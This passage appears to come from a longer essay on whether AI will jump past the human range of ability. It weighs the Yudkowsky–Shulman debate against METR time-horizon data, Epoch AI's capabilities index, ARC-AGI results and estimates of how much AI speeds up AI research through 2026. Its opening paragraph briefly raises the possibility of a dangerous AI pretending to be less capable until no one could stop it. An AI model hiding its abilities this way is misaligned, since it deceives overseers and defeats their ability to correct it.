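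Yudkowsky thinks a precursor can have most of a technology without having much of its effect. He points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling 10% as many transactions. He also thinks world output is the wrong thing to watch. Regulators might keep a good self-driving car off the roads for years, so useful AI could exist without much effect on growth. A dangerous system might also pretend to be less able until no one could stop it.

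These last two objections are good, but they concern the test more than AI itself. An AI could improve smoothly for ten years and still fail the test if laws kept it out of the economy until the end, so a failed test wouldn't prove that capability had jumped.

### Fast without a jump

In the same 2021 discussions, Shulman defended a position between the two. He expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI systems contributed to research on software and chips, but he didn't expect a jump. Thousands or millions of people work on technology, so their separate discoveries tend to average out into a fairly steady trend, and he thought the history of computer science showed this. A huge leap with no inferior predecessors would be an additional miracle, and it would have to happen just as the feedback from AI to AI research was taking off.

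He also noted that machines had been overtaking people in one field after another for decades, and were learning language and mathematics with far less computing than a human brain uses. He conceded that AI was somewhat more likely to pass a given milestone during an unusually productive stretch, such as the one that began when researchers moved neural networks onto graphics processors. But he thought even such a stretch would probably not bring a leap without precedent in computer science.

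The chess figures show how Shulman's two expectations fit together. Programs took 49 years to cross the human range, gaining about 43 rating points a year. If research had been fast enough to make the same gain every day, they would have crossed it in seven weeks. Each day's program would still have been only slightly better than the previous day's, and the ratings would have risen in a straight line. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely.

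A gradual rise in this sense can still be fast. If the human range is narrow or the trend is steep, de novo AI could go from worse than every accountant to better than all of them in a few weeks without a jump.

Premise 4 is then false as stated, but someone who prefers emulations could replace it with a better one. Even if an emulated accountant appeared suddenly, the quality of her thinking would stay within the human range until somebody improved her brain, whereas a de novo system on a steep trend would leave that range if its developers carried on as before. The contrast between the two technologies depends on how long de novo AI stays within the human range, and smooth progress could make that period short or long.

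## How AI has moved through the human range since 2023

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of those that take 12 hours. These three years are a direct test of Premise 4, that de novo AI may jump past the human range. If there was a jump, at least one model should have been far ahead of the earlier trend when it appeared.

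### METR's time horizon

The task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a human expert needs. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than the expert, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system works for two hours.

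METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the system's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, a system with a 12-hour horizon also completes 80% of three-hour tasks.

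| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

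The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 update. In March METR corrected an error that had raised some recent values by up to about a fifth, so the fourth and fifth rows may be slightly too high.

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's January figures show the time horizon doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply it by about 3.6, 7 and 17. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year but expected it to fall in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly moving computing power into reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and couldn't keep increasing its share for long.

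Claude Opus 4.6 looks the most like a jump. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon had grown from about five hours to about 12 in two and a half months. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, that much progress should take about 112 days, so the model arrived some five weeks early. If it doubles every 131 days, the model was about three months early. Neither lead is large, and the confidence interval is wide enough that there may have been no lead.

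The trend was still fast enough to surprise a specialist. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of it being below about 15 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

### What METR can't measure above 16 hours

METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks it completes. Its January suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the others. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it measured at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

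Timothy Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were getting harder to measure.

The series is therefore good evidence against a large jump between 2023 and the end of 2025, but weak evidence about 2026. With its January suite, METR couldn't distinguish a model with a 200-hour horizon from one with a 30-hour horizon.

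The tasks are also unlike most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that they never involve working with other people and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR acknowledges these limits and compares the person being timed to a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. An accountant who has known her clients for ten years can do in an hour what would take a newcomer a week. A system with a 12-hour horizon may therefore be well short of replacing her.

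### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index reduces the problem of ceilings by combining many tests. A statistical model estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each test from the same results, much as chess ratings are calculated from games between different players. Epoch AI can then compare an AI system from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they took mostly different tests.

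| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The earlier rate is less certain because it relies partly on sparse data from before 2023. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI also finds that since September 2024 the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year, while models without this kind of reasoning have gained only 6 points a year. It estimates that growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024.

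Progress sped up without a sudden jump. One year after the change, the best model was about 7 points above the old trend, which is nearly a year's progress at the old pace. A forecast extrapolated from 2023 would have been badly wrong by then, though no single model caused the error. The fastest rise in the table was 6 points in three months, from o1-mini to o1. At the new pace of 14 points a year, that gain would take about five months, so o1 was only about two months ahead.

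AI's progress has probably been steady partly because its inputs grow steadily. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing power 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together, these increase the effective computing power behind AI roughly tenfold a year. Companies can't install ten years' worth of chips overnight, and the gains in algorithms have mostly come from many small changes. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the two men's old predictions, credits Hanson with foreseeing how much AI would depend on hardware.

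Progress could be fast even though the line is straight. The points have no natural unit, so a gain of 15 might be a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another. METR's time horizons doubled several times while the index rose by the same number of points each year.

### One test, crossed in nine months

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Human testers averaged 60%. The best AI score was about 3% in May 2025 and over 80% in February 2026.

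Steady improvement could produce a jump much like this one. If a system started at 3% and its odds of solving a puzzle rose fivefold every three months, it would score about 13% after three months, 44% after six and 79% after nine. The score rises fastest in the middle of the range because it can't go below 0% or above 100%. Epoch AI's general index rose at about its usual rate during the same nine months.

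The next test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in unfamiliar games and measures how efficiently it learns to play them. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI system scored 0.5%, even though AI had just overtaken the average human tester on an earlier set of puzzles. By the foundation's figures, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's test with its standard software around the model, and 99.9% with other software that rival developers couldn't use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces the higher figure and describes the test as saturated. The 37-point difference comes from the software around the model, not the model's own ability. The foundation warned that even a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because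 the test's games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

The choice of tests makes jumps look more common than they are. Researchers have little reason to publish a new test that existing systems already pass, so the first scores are usually close to zero. Developers then work on the weaknesses the test exposes. A rapid climb on one test is therefore weak evidence of a jump in general ability. It would still matter to anyone who depended on people being better at that skill, since AI might go from barely able to do it to better than most people in only a few months.

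### Why there is no single date for human level

An average across many tests also hides how uneven AI's abilities are. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee splits Epoch AI's index by subject. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The differences are much larger outside the subjects that AI companies focus on. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

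If AI is much better at some tasks than others, it would take years to cross the human range. Suppose its time horizon is ten hours in programming and 36 seconds in some office work, a thousandfold difference. If both double every 131 days, AI would reach ten hours in the office work about three and a half years after it did in programming. By then, it could be far better at programming than any human.

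AI performance can vary sharply even among tasks of the same length in the same field. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A human expert who could do the first third would probably manage most of the others too.

Newer systems are uneven in other ways. *From AGI to ASI* describes one AI system that converted a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and others that found proofs of open mathematical problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. A new office assistant with no technical skill would often do better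 at that. Most of the feedback Mowshowitz collected on the model was negative.

An emulated accountant, by contrast, would gain all her abilities at once. As soon as she worked properly, she could read a contract, notice that a client was worried and learn a new tax rule, each about as well as the person she was copied from. Designed AI reaches human level in these abilities at different times, so there is no single day when it becomes "human-level" that people can wait for before they start preparing. By the time it matches a person at the last of these abilities, it will probably be far better than a person at the first.

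### How much AI is speeding up AI research

AI will probably leave the human range sooner if it helps build its successors. Companies and outside researchers have used several methods to measure how much it helps, with very different results.

| What was measured at Anthropic | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' guesses about their own productivity, October 2026 | Staff, in informal polls | About 12 times higher with AI |
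| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | Anthropic | 8 times higher |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| Pace of improvement on a benchmark index since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.9 times the earlier pace |

The estimates are lower for the company's actual progress than for individual workers. An engineer who produces eight times as much code doesn't produce eight times as many useful ideas, and Anthropic calls the code figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the polls very little weight because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster worker doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026)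 had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they examined scores for unreleased models, staffing and computing data, and interviewed about 15 people. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and attributed about 80% of it to AI. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have been only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

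Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

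Anthropic had reached a more cautious conclusion in its August risk report. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company had set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and didn't believe it had reached that point. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

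Unreleased models also affect whether progress looks like a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. With the internal models included, the step becomes a steeper slope. If a company improves its models every few weeks but releases them every few months, outsiders will see progress in steps. The public would then get less warning than the smooth internal trend could have given.

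### Evidence that the speed-up is smaller in open-ended work

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from real work at OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark them.

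Slower progress on real tasks at OpenAI is compatible with METR's findings about Anthropic. AI could double the pace of progress on well-defined tasks while remaining poor at choosing what to investigate. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and raising scores, so AI may help its own developers more than most other scientists. The work AI does poorly would still have to wait for human researchers, which is one of the bottlenecks that economists expect to weaken the research loop. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times as new data arrived.

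### Gradual, but not slow

For at least three years, de novo AI has done a growing share of what people do, with each leading model somewhat better than the last. So far, it has not jumped past the human range in general ability. It has therefore given people experience with machines of roughly human ability, as emulations would. This fits fairly well with Shulman's 2021 forecast of a steady trend that would speed up once AI contributed to AI research.

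But three years is a short time compared with the 49 that chess programs took to get from a beginner's level to that of the best player. Language models went from four-minute programming tasks to 12-hour ones in under three years, and the largest changes of pace since 2023 have been accelerations. Nothing in either series suggests that progress slows when a system reaches human level at a task, and AI that has overtaken mathematicians or programmers keeps improving at that work before its other abilities catch up.

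De novo AI also has the advantages that were supposed to make emulations powerful. Its owners can copy a trained model onto any suitable machine, and the model already does many tasks faster than people do. *From AGI to ASI* estimates conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

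The $10 million emulated accountant, whose cost halves every two years, would take about thirteen years to become as cheap as a human accountant. A de novo system that started at the same price, but whose cost fell by 75% each year, would take a little over three years.
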